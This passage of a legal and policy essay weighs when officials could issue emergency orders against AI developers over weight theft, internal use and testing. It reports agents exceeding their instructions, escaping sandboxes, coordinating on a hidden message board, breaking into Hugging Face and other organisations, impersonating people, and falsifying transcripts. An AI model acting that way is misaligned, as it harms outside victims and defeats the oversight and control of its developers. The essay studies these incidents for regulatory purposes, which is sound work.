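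These are the odds of a theft, but an emergency law is about injury. If one theft in 20 would eventually lead to a disaster, the chance that a theft in the next 45 days leads to one is about 1 in 1,550. Over two years, it is nearly 1 in 100. The official should count those disasters even if they happen years later, because an order to the developer can't prevent them once the weights are stolen. But she should not count every theft as a disaster, since some thieves would never hurt anyone.

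Over a five-month review, the same assumptions give a chance of about 1 in 470. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Beaver Valley reactor over a similar risk, a 1-in-500 chance that an earthquake would overload its weakest supports during a review of the same length. On these numbers, the risk of theft could be serious enough for an emergency order under a statute whose only test was whether public safety required one.

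However, the commission could draw on the record of past earthquakes, and nobody has a comparable record of weight thefts. Thieves also choose when and where to strike. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the 45-day chance of theft could be anywhere from about 0.1 to about 12 per cent. After the Michigan ruling, an agency that could not explain where its estimate came from would probably lose in court.

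The official also needs to know how much an order would help. If better security cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 4 per cent, the 45-day chance would fall from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. The order would prevent a theft in about one case in 125, and only if the developer installed the protection on the first day. RAND warned that some measures at the highest security level might take years.

### Before, during and after a theft

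Until there is some sign of a thief, harm cannot be near, because all six steps still lie ahead. Whether harm could occur before the procedure ends depends on the estimates and on how slowly the government acts. Present risk is easy to show, but it would be just as easy to show at other times.

Harm can become imminent in the middle sense when the developer or an intelligence agency detects an intruder. If experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that the intruder will have a full copy of the weights within two days, no ordinary procedure can finish in time, even in a government with a 45-day process. An official would probably still fail the strict test from *Clapper*, the surveillance case, because the thief would have to run the model and use it against someone, and the injury could be months away.

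In this situation the developer has strong reasons to act on its own, and it can usually act faster than a government. A government order would matter if the developer refused to disconnect the systems that held the weights. It might refuse because disconnecting them would also stop its research, and it would bear all of that loss but only part of the harm from a theft. An order might also matter if the intruder were an employee with authority over the response.

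After a theft, it is easier to show that harm is imminent, but orders against the developer are less able to prevent it. If the police learn that the thief plans to attack a power grid on Friday, the danger meets even the strict test. Yet ordering the developer to delete its copy would not affect the thief's copy, and might deprive the grid's engineers of the best tool for finding the weaknesses the thief would exploit. The most useful orders at this stage would require the developer to preserve its records, tell officials what the model can do and help them warn likely victims.

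Those steps depend on someone reporting the theft. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would class any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas California's definition requires a death or injury.

### What the data-breach cases add

American judges have already had to decide when stolen information makes later misuse imminent. After a data breach, people often sue before anyone has misused their details, so they have to show that a future harm is imminent, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* did.

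In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), hackers had stolen card data from a department store chain. The breach exposed about 350,000 cards, and criminals had already used about 9,200 of them. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, let customers sue even if their cards had not yet been misused. The judges asked why hackers would steal such data if not to make fraudulent charges or steal identities sooner or later.

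*McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021) reached the opposite result. An employee had accidentally emailed colleagues a spreadsheet containing Social Security numbers and other details of about 130 current and former staff. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the workers could not sue over the risk of future identity theft. It considered whether someone had deliberately targeted the data, whether anyone had misused any of it, and whether such data exposes people to identity theft. The details were sensitive, but nobody had tried to steal them and there was no sign of misuse.

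The Third Circuit looked at similar factors in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022). A ransomware gang had broken into a company's systems, stolen employees' records and published them on the dark web. The court let a former employee sue even though she had not reported any identity theft, because the gang had acted deliberately and had already made the records available to other criminals.

These rulings suggest that a deliberate theft of model weights can make misuse imminent, but that weak security alone does not. A theft that ended with the weights on a criminal forum would resemble *Clemens*. An engineer who accidentally copied the weights to the wrong internal server would resemble the employee in *McMorris*, provided that nobody else had taken them.

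The comparison with stolen card numbers fails in several ways, most of which make an emergency order harder to justify. A stolen card number is useful for little except fraud against its owner, so the judges in *Remijas* could infer the thief's purpose from the theft. Someone might steal weights to save the cost of training a model, to sell them or to learn how a rival works. Card fraud is also common enough for a court to know how often it follows a breach, while nobody has comparable figures for stolen models. Finally, the plaintiffs only had to show that they could sue, at a stage when judges generally assume that the facts in the complaint are true, whereas an official who halts a company's work needs evidence.

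The comparison with data breaches understates the danger in one respect. Judges in breach cases could wait for a theft because victims could still limit the damage afterwards. A bank can cancel a stolen card within minutes, and a person can freeze new credit. A government that waits for a dangerous model to be stolen has fewer ways to limit the damage, because no one can cancel the stolen weights.

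### What an order could still prevent

Halting training would not protect the existing weights, so an order against theft would have to require isolating or encrypting them. An undeployed model is easier to isolate than one with customers. RAND noted that developers usually need to keep models available online, which limits how far they can isolate them. Its Level 5 measures would keep weights on a completely separate network except during production use. A developer would lose very little by disconnecting a shelved model, which has no production use. But if staff used the model every day to write code, the same order could stop much of the company's work.

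Encryption suits a shelved model because nobody is running it. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, and the developer can keep the key somewhere else and require several people to release it. A model in use has to be decrypted, so it needs protection inside the computers that run it. RAND's experts strongly favoured hardware that could provide this, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

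Weights are a specific thing that an order could isolate. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a short conversation. Even if the weights were locked up, a departing researcher could take the method for making them, although whoever received it would still need the computing power for a new training run.

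An order could also make theft more likely. If officials publicly named the model and called it dangerous, they would alert thieves to it. Staff who had to move terabytes of weights in a hurry might leave a copy behind or misconfigure the new system. A sensible order would therefore be confidential at first and would require a result, such as no outside connection by a certain date, but let the developer choose a safe way to achieve it. The FRONTIER Act might not allow even this for a shelved model, because section 8 omits storage.

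### An emergency that never ends

The case for acting before a theft is that the weights can no longer be protected once someone else has a copy. The Michigan ruling's example of the deteriorating nuclear plant supports this. If intruders can stay hidden for years, waiting for one is a poor plan, because the government might detect the thief only after the weights had been copied.

Critics can reply that this would make every valuable model a permanent emergency. A bank is always at risk of robbery, but nobody thinks this lets the police close it without a hearing. If the risk of theft is a constant 10 per cent a year, the chance of theft over the next 45 days is 1.3 per cent today and will be the same a year from now if the weights are still there, so it gives an official no particular reason to act this week. A power that she could use on any day would amount to a licensing system without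 the notice, hearings and published standards that normally come with one.

The reply is right about constant risks, but it depends on the government having another way to deal with them. Banks already have to meet security rules that regulators can enforce through ordinary procedure. If no law requires a developer to guard a shelved model, the constant risk of theft remains. The better answer is for the legislature to set a security standard for stored weights and give officials an ordinary way to enforce it. It could then reserve emergency orders for a change in the risk, such as a detected intruder, a specific warning from an intelligence agency or the failure of an important control.

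A test that revealed much stronger hacking skills could also raise the risk of theft, because more thieves would want the model. But if the result tripled the yearly chance of theft to 30 per cent, the chance within 45 days would still be only about 4.3 per cent. A government with a 45-day procedure could usually hold its hearing before any theft, unless the model could kill so many people that even a 4 per cent chance of losing control of it was too high.

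## Can a model used only inside its developer pose imminent harm?

A shelved model can't hurt anyone until somebody steals it or starts using it. A model in internal use already writes code, runs programs and answers questions from staff. It could harm people outside the company if an employee misused it, if it did something nobody had asked for, or if it helped the company build more dangerous models sooner. These dangers develop at very different speeds.

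### How much work the models do

Most of what outsiders know about the scale of internal use comes from the developers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, which run its live systems. Anthropic also estimated that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Axios reported that staff made heavy use of the unreleased Model 2, which appeared more powerful than Anthropic's top Mythos model.

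A company that sells coding tools has a commercial reason to advertise how much it relies on them, and the share of code a model writes doesn't show how carefully people check it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some independent evidence of companies' reliance on models. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, did significant engineering work at those companies. When people could easily check the results, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment. METR depended on the companies for information about how staff used the models.

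An official deciding whether to act would care less about the share of code than about how many agents run at once, what they can access and who is monitoring them. An agent editing a draft memo can do little damage before someone notices, but one installing updates on thousands of customers' machines could do a great deal in a few minutes, even though no customer has access to the model.

### Apollo's argument

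In April 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Apollo argued that AI developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, so the benefits and dangers will appear there first. It cited forecasts from developers and independent experts that AI could match or exceed human abilities by 2030. Companies often apply weaker safeguards to internal models, and Apollo found that hardly any rules governed their use.

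Apollo worried most about two outcomes. In the first, a company might let a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, do AI research. The model could then influence the design of its successors until people lost control of them. In the second, the few people who ran the company could use its best models to gain great power while nobody outside noticed.

One objection is that a company suffers much of the damage when its model misbehaves on its own systems, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than a manufacturer whose customers bear the risk. But competition between companies weakens that incentive, and the incentive does not deter a chief executive who misuses a model deliberately.

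Apollo's case for rules on internal use is strong. It is weaker as evidence of an emergency, because a forecast for 2030 gave governments nearly five years to act, and few ordinary procedures take that long. But secrecy could use up much of that time, because a government can't act until it knows about the danger. Kwon and Casper point out that public scrutiny often pushes companies to improve released products with visible problems, and that internal use has no such check.

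### When an employee misuses the model

A thief has to complete six steps before stolen weights can hurt anyone. An employee can skip the first three, because she already has access to the model, doesn't need to copy it and can run it on the company's computers. She can also skip the fourth if she has a version that never refuses. She then has to find a harmful use and carry it out. An employee with hacking experience and a grudge could attack a hospital's network the same evening she decided to. A biological weapon would take either of them far longer.

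The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run during 133 million chats with contractors. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), about 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. A setting meant only for the company's own staff had turned off the filters and the logging.

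Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, about 1 in 111,000, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clear malicious use, but it admitted that the discovery made it more likely that other problems had gone unnoticed.

If the screening caught every serious attempt, the result is fairly reassuring. As a statistical rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of people observed gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that never happened. With 50,000 contractors, the limit is about 1 in 17,000 over the 11 months. At that rate, a company with 5,000 similar people would have at most 0.3 malicious users on average in the same period. But contractors who assumed that the filters were working had little reason to try anything, and the screening may have missed a careful request. Employees also tend to have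 more skill and wider access than contractors.

An official who knew about the gap would have had specific evidence that a safeguard had failed. The drug statute treats a failure of controls as an imminent danger if it makes an immediate threat of death or serious injury substantially likely. It was unclear whether the gap did so, because a contractor would also have needed the intent and skill to make a weapon. An order could still have been useful under a looser test, since the gap lasted more than seven times as long as a 45-day procedure.

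But no official knew. In its risk report that February, Anthropic had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it disclosed the gap in August, about four months after the filters came back on. By then the danger was over, as it was in *Meghrig*, where the restaurant company had already removed the petroleum.

If the danger comes from one employee, the company can cancel her password within minutes and the police can arrest her, without an emergency order against the developer. An order makes more sense if the company's controls have failed for everyone, or if the person misusing the model is the one who would normally cancel passwords.

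### When the model acts outside its instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's tests had not predicted.

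In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent about an hour getting past limits meant to block outside access.

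OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest, also used the method and credited the post. Nobody was hurt, since the post only described a better way to train small models. But OpenAI could not take the method back, just as a developer could not take back stolen weights.

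No government could have issued an order within that hour. Officials can use even the quickest emergency power only after they learn of the danger, so an order could prevent a second incident but not the first. To prevent the first, the developer needs to set limits before the model starts work.

The incident helps with a problem raised by the 1974 coal ruling, that a court would have to guess at an undeployed model's normal use. If a model is used internally, the court can look at the company's records of what staff asked for and what the model did. If a developer wanted to continue as before after an incident like OpenAI's, those records would be good evidence that the model would exceed its instructions again.

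Posting code in the wrong place would be weaker evidence that someone would get hurt, and after the Michigan ruling, an official has to describe the harm with some precision. The case would be much stronger if the model maintained software for hospitals and had twice installed updates that staff had told it to leave alone. A third bad update could shut down equipment that night, which would meet even the strict test of imminence.

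Connections like these matter more as models write more of the software that outsiders depend on. Anthropic lists reviews of code changes among its safeguards, and a careful reviewer should catch a dangerous update before customers receive it. That protection would be lost if an agent could bypass the review or if the reviewer had too many changes to read.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents used inside the four developers it assessed could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not sustain them against serious countermeasures.

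### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes ratings of the danger from its own models' behaviour. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself, "very low but not negligible". In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

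In August Anthropic raised its general rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month applies the rating to "misalignment in high-stakes settings"; the February edition used the heading of sabotage instead. The report covers the period up to 15 July and concentrates on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

The August rating estimates the chance that a model's own misaligned behaviour leads to a catastrophe. It doesn't cover an employee who misuses an obedient model, although Anthropic separately considers the possibility that someone deliberately trains bad goals into a model. The company rates automated research and chemical and biological weapons separately, so the contractors' missing filters don't affect this "low" rating.

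In its analysis, Anthropic treats internal use as the likelier source of a catastrophe from misalignment, describing harm through external use as "unlikely compared with internal usage". This undercuts the common-sense view that release is the critical moment, at least for this kind of harm. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from internal use, reversible or not, if it comes from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about.

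The company is less confident in its safeguards against a flaw it has not found. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, but that if they do, its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on the company detecting misalignment before it does damage. Tests can fail to detect it, as OpenAI's did when they missed its long-running model's behaviour.

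A rating of "low" would not settle a court case because it gives neither a probability nor a date. Someone could reasonably call a 1-in-500 risk low, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed reactors over odds of about that size. Without a date, a judge could not use the rating to determine whether harm would come before ordinary procedure ended. The government could point out that the rating had risen, but Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence might still support "very low", and a more cautious estimate is different from a new threat, such as a detected intruder.

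Outside checks on the rating are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. METR expected different terms for later reviews.

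If an official used these ratings as grounds for a halt, developers might also disclose less next time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. California already requires summaries of internal-use risk, but a developer that feared an emergency order could put as little in them as the law allowed. Officials can't rely on companies to volunteer evidence against themselves, so an emergency power over internal use needs inspectors or detailed reporting duties behind it.

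OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI was responding partly to the Hugging Face breach, which started in testing rather than in ordinary staff use.

### Does faster research count as harm?

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous models arrive sooner. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", reasoning that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of the tests. One changed answer in the survey would shift the result by about six percentage points. By August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic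 rated the risk low and was less confident in its estimate.

Suppose researchers were 24 months away from building a model that could help an amateur cause a mass killing. If AI made their research one and a half times as fast, they would build it in 16 months. A government whose ordinary procedure took 18 months could have finished in time at the old pace, but not at the faster one. Under the formula from the discussion of emergency law, the danger would now seem imminent, although the future model would be no more dangerous than before.

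That conclusion is premature. In the Michigan ruling, the deteriorating nuclear plant could be an emergency three years before the outage because acting later would not prevent it. Here, the government could still stop the later, dangerous model when the developer started training it or when tests first revealed what it could do. As long as the government had the power to act on that model in time, it would not have to stop today's model to prevent the harm.

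A stronger version of the argument relies on feedback, as does Apollo's concern about AI research. Suppose the next model takes six months to build, and each model then helps to build its successor in two-thirds of the time. The four models after it would take 4 months, then about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. If this never slowed down, any number of generations would fit into 18 months, because 6 ÷ (1 − ⅔) = 18. Work on the fifth model would begin a little over 14 months from the start, and from then on each new model would take less time to build than a 45-day procedure takes to complete.

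Even on those assumptions, the official would have more than a year to prepare. The assumptions are also generous, because experiments need chips, and faster programmers don't let a company build each new data centre in two-thirds of the time. Anthropic estimates that the current speed-up is less than double. But the calculation shows why a government should write its rules before the last generation.

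Having less time to respond is a loss, but it is different from an injury. If a town learns that a flood will arrive in two days instead of four, nobody has drowned, but the town has half as long to move people to higher ground and should start evacuating sooner. For AI, the equivalent measures are duties to report how fast research is moving, a quicker ordinary procedure, and earlier security work at the hospitals and power companies that a hostile user might attack. Faster research can also help with that work, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them.

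The FRONTIER Act supports the same conclusion. The bill covers a disaster only if the model causes it in one of three ways, and speeding up research is not among them. A Secretary could argue that a model contributes to an incident if it helps build a second model that causes it, but a judge could fairly ask why she didn't wait and restrict the second model.

### Halting the model or limiting its use

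Internal use is already happening, so an emergency order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would have an activity to stop. The order would also work immediately, because once staff and agents can no longer use the model, employees can't misuse it and it can't act on its own.

However, a halt can be very disruptive. An order covering every model at a company that relied on them for most of its code would delay security fixes along with other work. Such an order would also have taken away the model that Anthropic used to search its contractors' conversations for misuse. An order limited to one unreleased model would be much less disruptive, since staff could go back to an older one.

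After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused internal access and later restored it with tighter limits. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the model's work throughout a session and can pause it for the user to check. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor, including one in which the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention.

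The company designed and graded this small test itself. The model might not attempt the same thing again when a situation is replayed, so some of the improvement may have been luck. OpenAI argues that it found the problems only because staff were using the model under supervision, and that halting use from the beginning would have left them undiscovered. That is a fair point when the likely damage is a misplaced post, but it would not justify supervised use of a model that could shut down a hospital within an hour.

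Narrower limits should match the danger. If the problem is staff misuse, an order could require working filters and logs, and allow only a few named people to use versions that never refuse. If the model exceeds its instructions, the order could cut its outside connections and require a person to approve anything that leaves the company. Either order would let most of the company's work continue, and the company could get the restrictions lifted by showing that it had fixed the problem.

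A halt is easier to supervise, though. An inspector can check whether a model is running, but judging whether a monitor works takes much more time and skill. A regulator with few technical staff might therefore start with a short halt and allow limited use once the developer has demonstrated its safeguards to an outsider. Section 8 would permit this.

A halt or a narrower limit would do little to slow AI research. If officials forbade a company to use one model for that research, its staff could switch to the next best model, and its rivals would carry on. Recovering the lost time would take rules that bind every developer. A legislature can write such rules in advance, but an official can't impose them through an emergency order against one company.

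## Can a model cause harm while it is being trained or tested?

A model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had given copies of the model a hacking test on isolated practice machines, and the copies got out and looked for ways to pass it. Nobody had stolen the weights, and no employee had asked for an attack. It is harder to say whether an official could have called the harm imminent beforehand, because that depends on what OpenAI knew, which changed from week to week.

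### The warnings before July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs that began in May and June for several research models the company did not plan to release. It calls the most important one Internal Model 1. During agentic training, a developer runs many copies of a model at once, each working as an agent on its own task. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and in many of these runs it did not allow them to access the internet or contact each other.

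On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet and used strangers' accounts to write files to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

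OpenAI was also running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its customers from using models for hacking, because the test can't measure a model's skill on a task it refuses. Before July, there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible.

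On 26 June agents in this test took administrator control of a software service inside OpenAI's research network. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The activity continued until the service crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had administrator control, took the service offline and cancelled their credentials. The leaders of that response did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

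### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On 9 July one of them broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single machine to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. The attack wound down on 13 July.

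METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and took complete control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

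In July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. METR concluded instead that most of the attack was an effort to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised anyone's score. An official would probably not have predicted this danger from the purpose of the test.

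METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from the removals the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. To analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. A court would need to treat such records with some care, even when the developer hands over everything.

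### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. A security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led responders to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, and told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) stressed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*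 how much worse such a delay could be if the target were a bank or a hospital.

OpenAI then took many of the steps an emergency order might have required. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of models and secured the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running Internal Model 1 and the models derived from it. It also encrypted the model and moved the checkpoints into restricted storage. But on 29 July staff found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use, which an order listing particular files would not have covered.

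An order against Internal Model 1 alone might not have ended the danger. On 19 July a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of an internal service.

OpenAI kept the weights instead of deleting them. In the inquiries that followed, 15 states told the company to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An order to delete the weights in the first week would have destroyed evidence that other officials needed, similar to the Chicago warehouse company's complaint about the destruction of its poultry.

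### How much of the harm came from the unreleased model?

Internal Model 1 was undeployed by any definition. OpenAI did not plan to release it, and only a small number of its staff used it, for research. But some of the harm came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI's customers could already use, which also took part in the attack with its usual safeguards reduced.

OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face to the unreleased model, Internal Model 1. The GPT-5.6 agents mostly repeated what others had discovered. For example, one reproduced an attack that had already worked, and another used a credential it found on the message board. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Because the two models shared the board, nobody can say exactly what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done alone, but the evidence suggests that the attack would have been much smaller without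 Internal Model 1.

### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists a fourth Anthropic case, disclosed later. In all four cases, the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a software-generated summary for the organisation's incident monitor, places the original three cases between April and July.

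A later case involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news report, says that a firm called Trajectory Labs told agents never to give up on obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. From 20 October, a week after Google launched the model, the agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the real set of problems.

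| Model | Unreleased at the time? | What it reached | Damage | Time to discovery by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | Yes | Hugging Face, a Modal customer's application and OpenAI's own network | Took private data, code and credentials | Nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's internal research prototype | Yes | Accounts unrelated to the test | Compromised the accounts, then backed off | Up to about three months |
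| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably | A third party's system | Read a user's personal information | Probably months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unclear | A real business with a name like that of the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records | Up to about three months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unclear | Outside systems that installed its software package | Put malicious software on those systems | Up to about three months |
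| Gemini 4 Argon | No | Epoch AI's live website | Tried to break in and impersonated staff | Trajectory Labs suspended testing 13 days after the first incident |

Only cases involving unreleased models directly show whether an undeployed model can cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* places Anthropic's cases, and similar ones at Meta, in pre-deployment testing. But Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and any test that began after that would have involved a model already on the market. The same doubt applies to Opus 4.7, which deleted a real company's records, some of the worst damage in the table. If Opus 4.7 was on sale by then, a regulator could have used laws that cover released products.

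Other disclosures are weaker evidence for the same reason. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases that the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI made public on the same day in August. In one, an agent faked identities to plant malware, and in another, an agent broke into a real website. According to the Hindustan Times, the institute recorded 19 cases of models using social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, and both models were already on the market when the institute reported.

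The table also shows that victims often cannot raise the alarm. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice, but it has a security team and uses AI to sort through its alerts. A small business might never connect missing records with a test at an AI company.

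Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Paganini (2026) in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*. That is about one intrusion in 47,000 runs. At this rate, a developer that carried out 1,000 runs a day would have about a 62 per cent chance of at least one intrusion during a 45-day procedure. This estimate is rough because the intrusions came from particular configuration mistakes and would cluster around them, and a developer that fixed the mistakes would face a lower risk. It also counts every intrusion, including one in which the model quickly backed off.

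### The evidence in late May

Suppose an official had known everything OpenAI's staff knew at each point, had power over unreleased models, and needed 45 days to complete ordinary procedure. She could never have used a statute that required a threat of death or serious injury, because nothing suggested that anyone would be hurt. Now suppose the statute also covered a serious break-in at another company.

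In late May, staff knew that OpenAI agents in a training run had reached the internet and were leaving notes for each other. Harm was not near, because nobody had a reason to expect a break-in that week. But the situation could have counted as a present risk, because containment had failed. Regulators acted against the Fort Detrick laboratory after a comparable failure, although in that case nobody disputed that the germs were dangerous, while the OpenAI agents had been looking for missing files.

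In the middle sense of imminence, harm is imminent if it would occur before the procedure ends. A 45-day procedure that began on 26 May would have ended on 10 July, one day after the break-in at the Modal customer's application and one day before the attack on Hugging Face. An official in May could not have known this timing, and the Michigan ruling would have required her to describe the harm with some precision. She could have offered little beyond the fact that agents had been online without permission, so she probably could not have proved that harm would occur before the procedure ended.

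An order at that point could have prevented the most harm, however. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that the training sometimes rewarded them. The agents that attacked in July came from a model trained while the message board and the internet access existed. If an official had halted those runs until OpenAI closed the gap, the model might never have learned to probe the limits. But the evidence for an order was weaker then than at any of the other dates.

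### The evidence on 27 June

A month later the case was much stronger. The agents were taking a hacking test without the usual filters, and responders knew the agents were moving through a network they should not have been able to enter. Anyone who compared this with the May observations would have seen that containment had failed twice in five weeks. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

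The strict test was still not met, because there was no identifiable outside target. The middle test probably was. Ordinary procedure would have run until 11 August, and it was reasonable to expect that agents with this ability and record would break into somebody's system during six more weeks of testing. The damage so far was on OpenAI's own machines, so an official would have had to explain why the victim might be outside the company. Her best evidence would have been the unauthorised internet access in May.

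A narrow order on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, could have suspended ExploitGym until someone independent had checked the containment. It would have delayed only one test, and OpenAI could have kept training and selling its other products in the meantime. The delay would still have mattered, because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and officials who halted them too readily would leave everyone knowing less about the models.

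### The evidence on 8 July

By 8 July staff knew agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and believed they had fixed the problem. If the repairs had been sound, the reasoning that protected the Denver airport would have protected OpenAI too.

But the repairs fixed only the weaknesses that responders had found. The model was the same, the filters were still off, and the test still included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. No outsider had confirmed that the rebuilt service was secure. An official could reasonably have found that another escape was likely before her procedure would have ended on 22 August, and that it might reach someone else's computers. On that view, harm before the end of the procedure was more clearly established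 than in June, and no one could seriously dispute that there was a present risk.

Nobody could yet have proved that harm was near, even though the break-in at the Modal customer's application was a day away and the one at Hugging Face three days away, because nobody at OpenAI knew that agents were back on the internet. An official who had to meet the strict test would have let the testing continue, based on the best information available. To be useful, an order would also have had to take effect immediately, because the attack would have been over before an order giving OpenAI a week to respond took effect.

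### Getting the news in time

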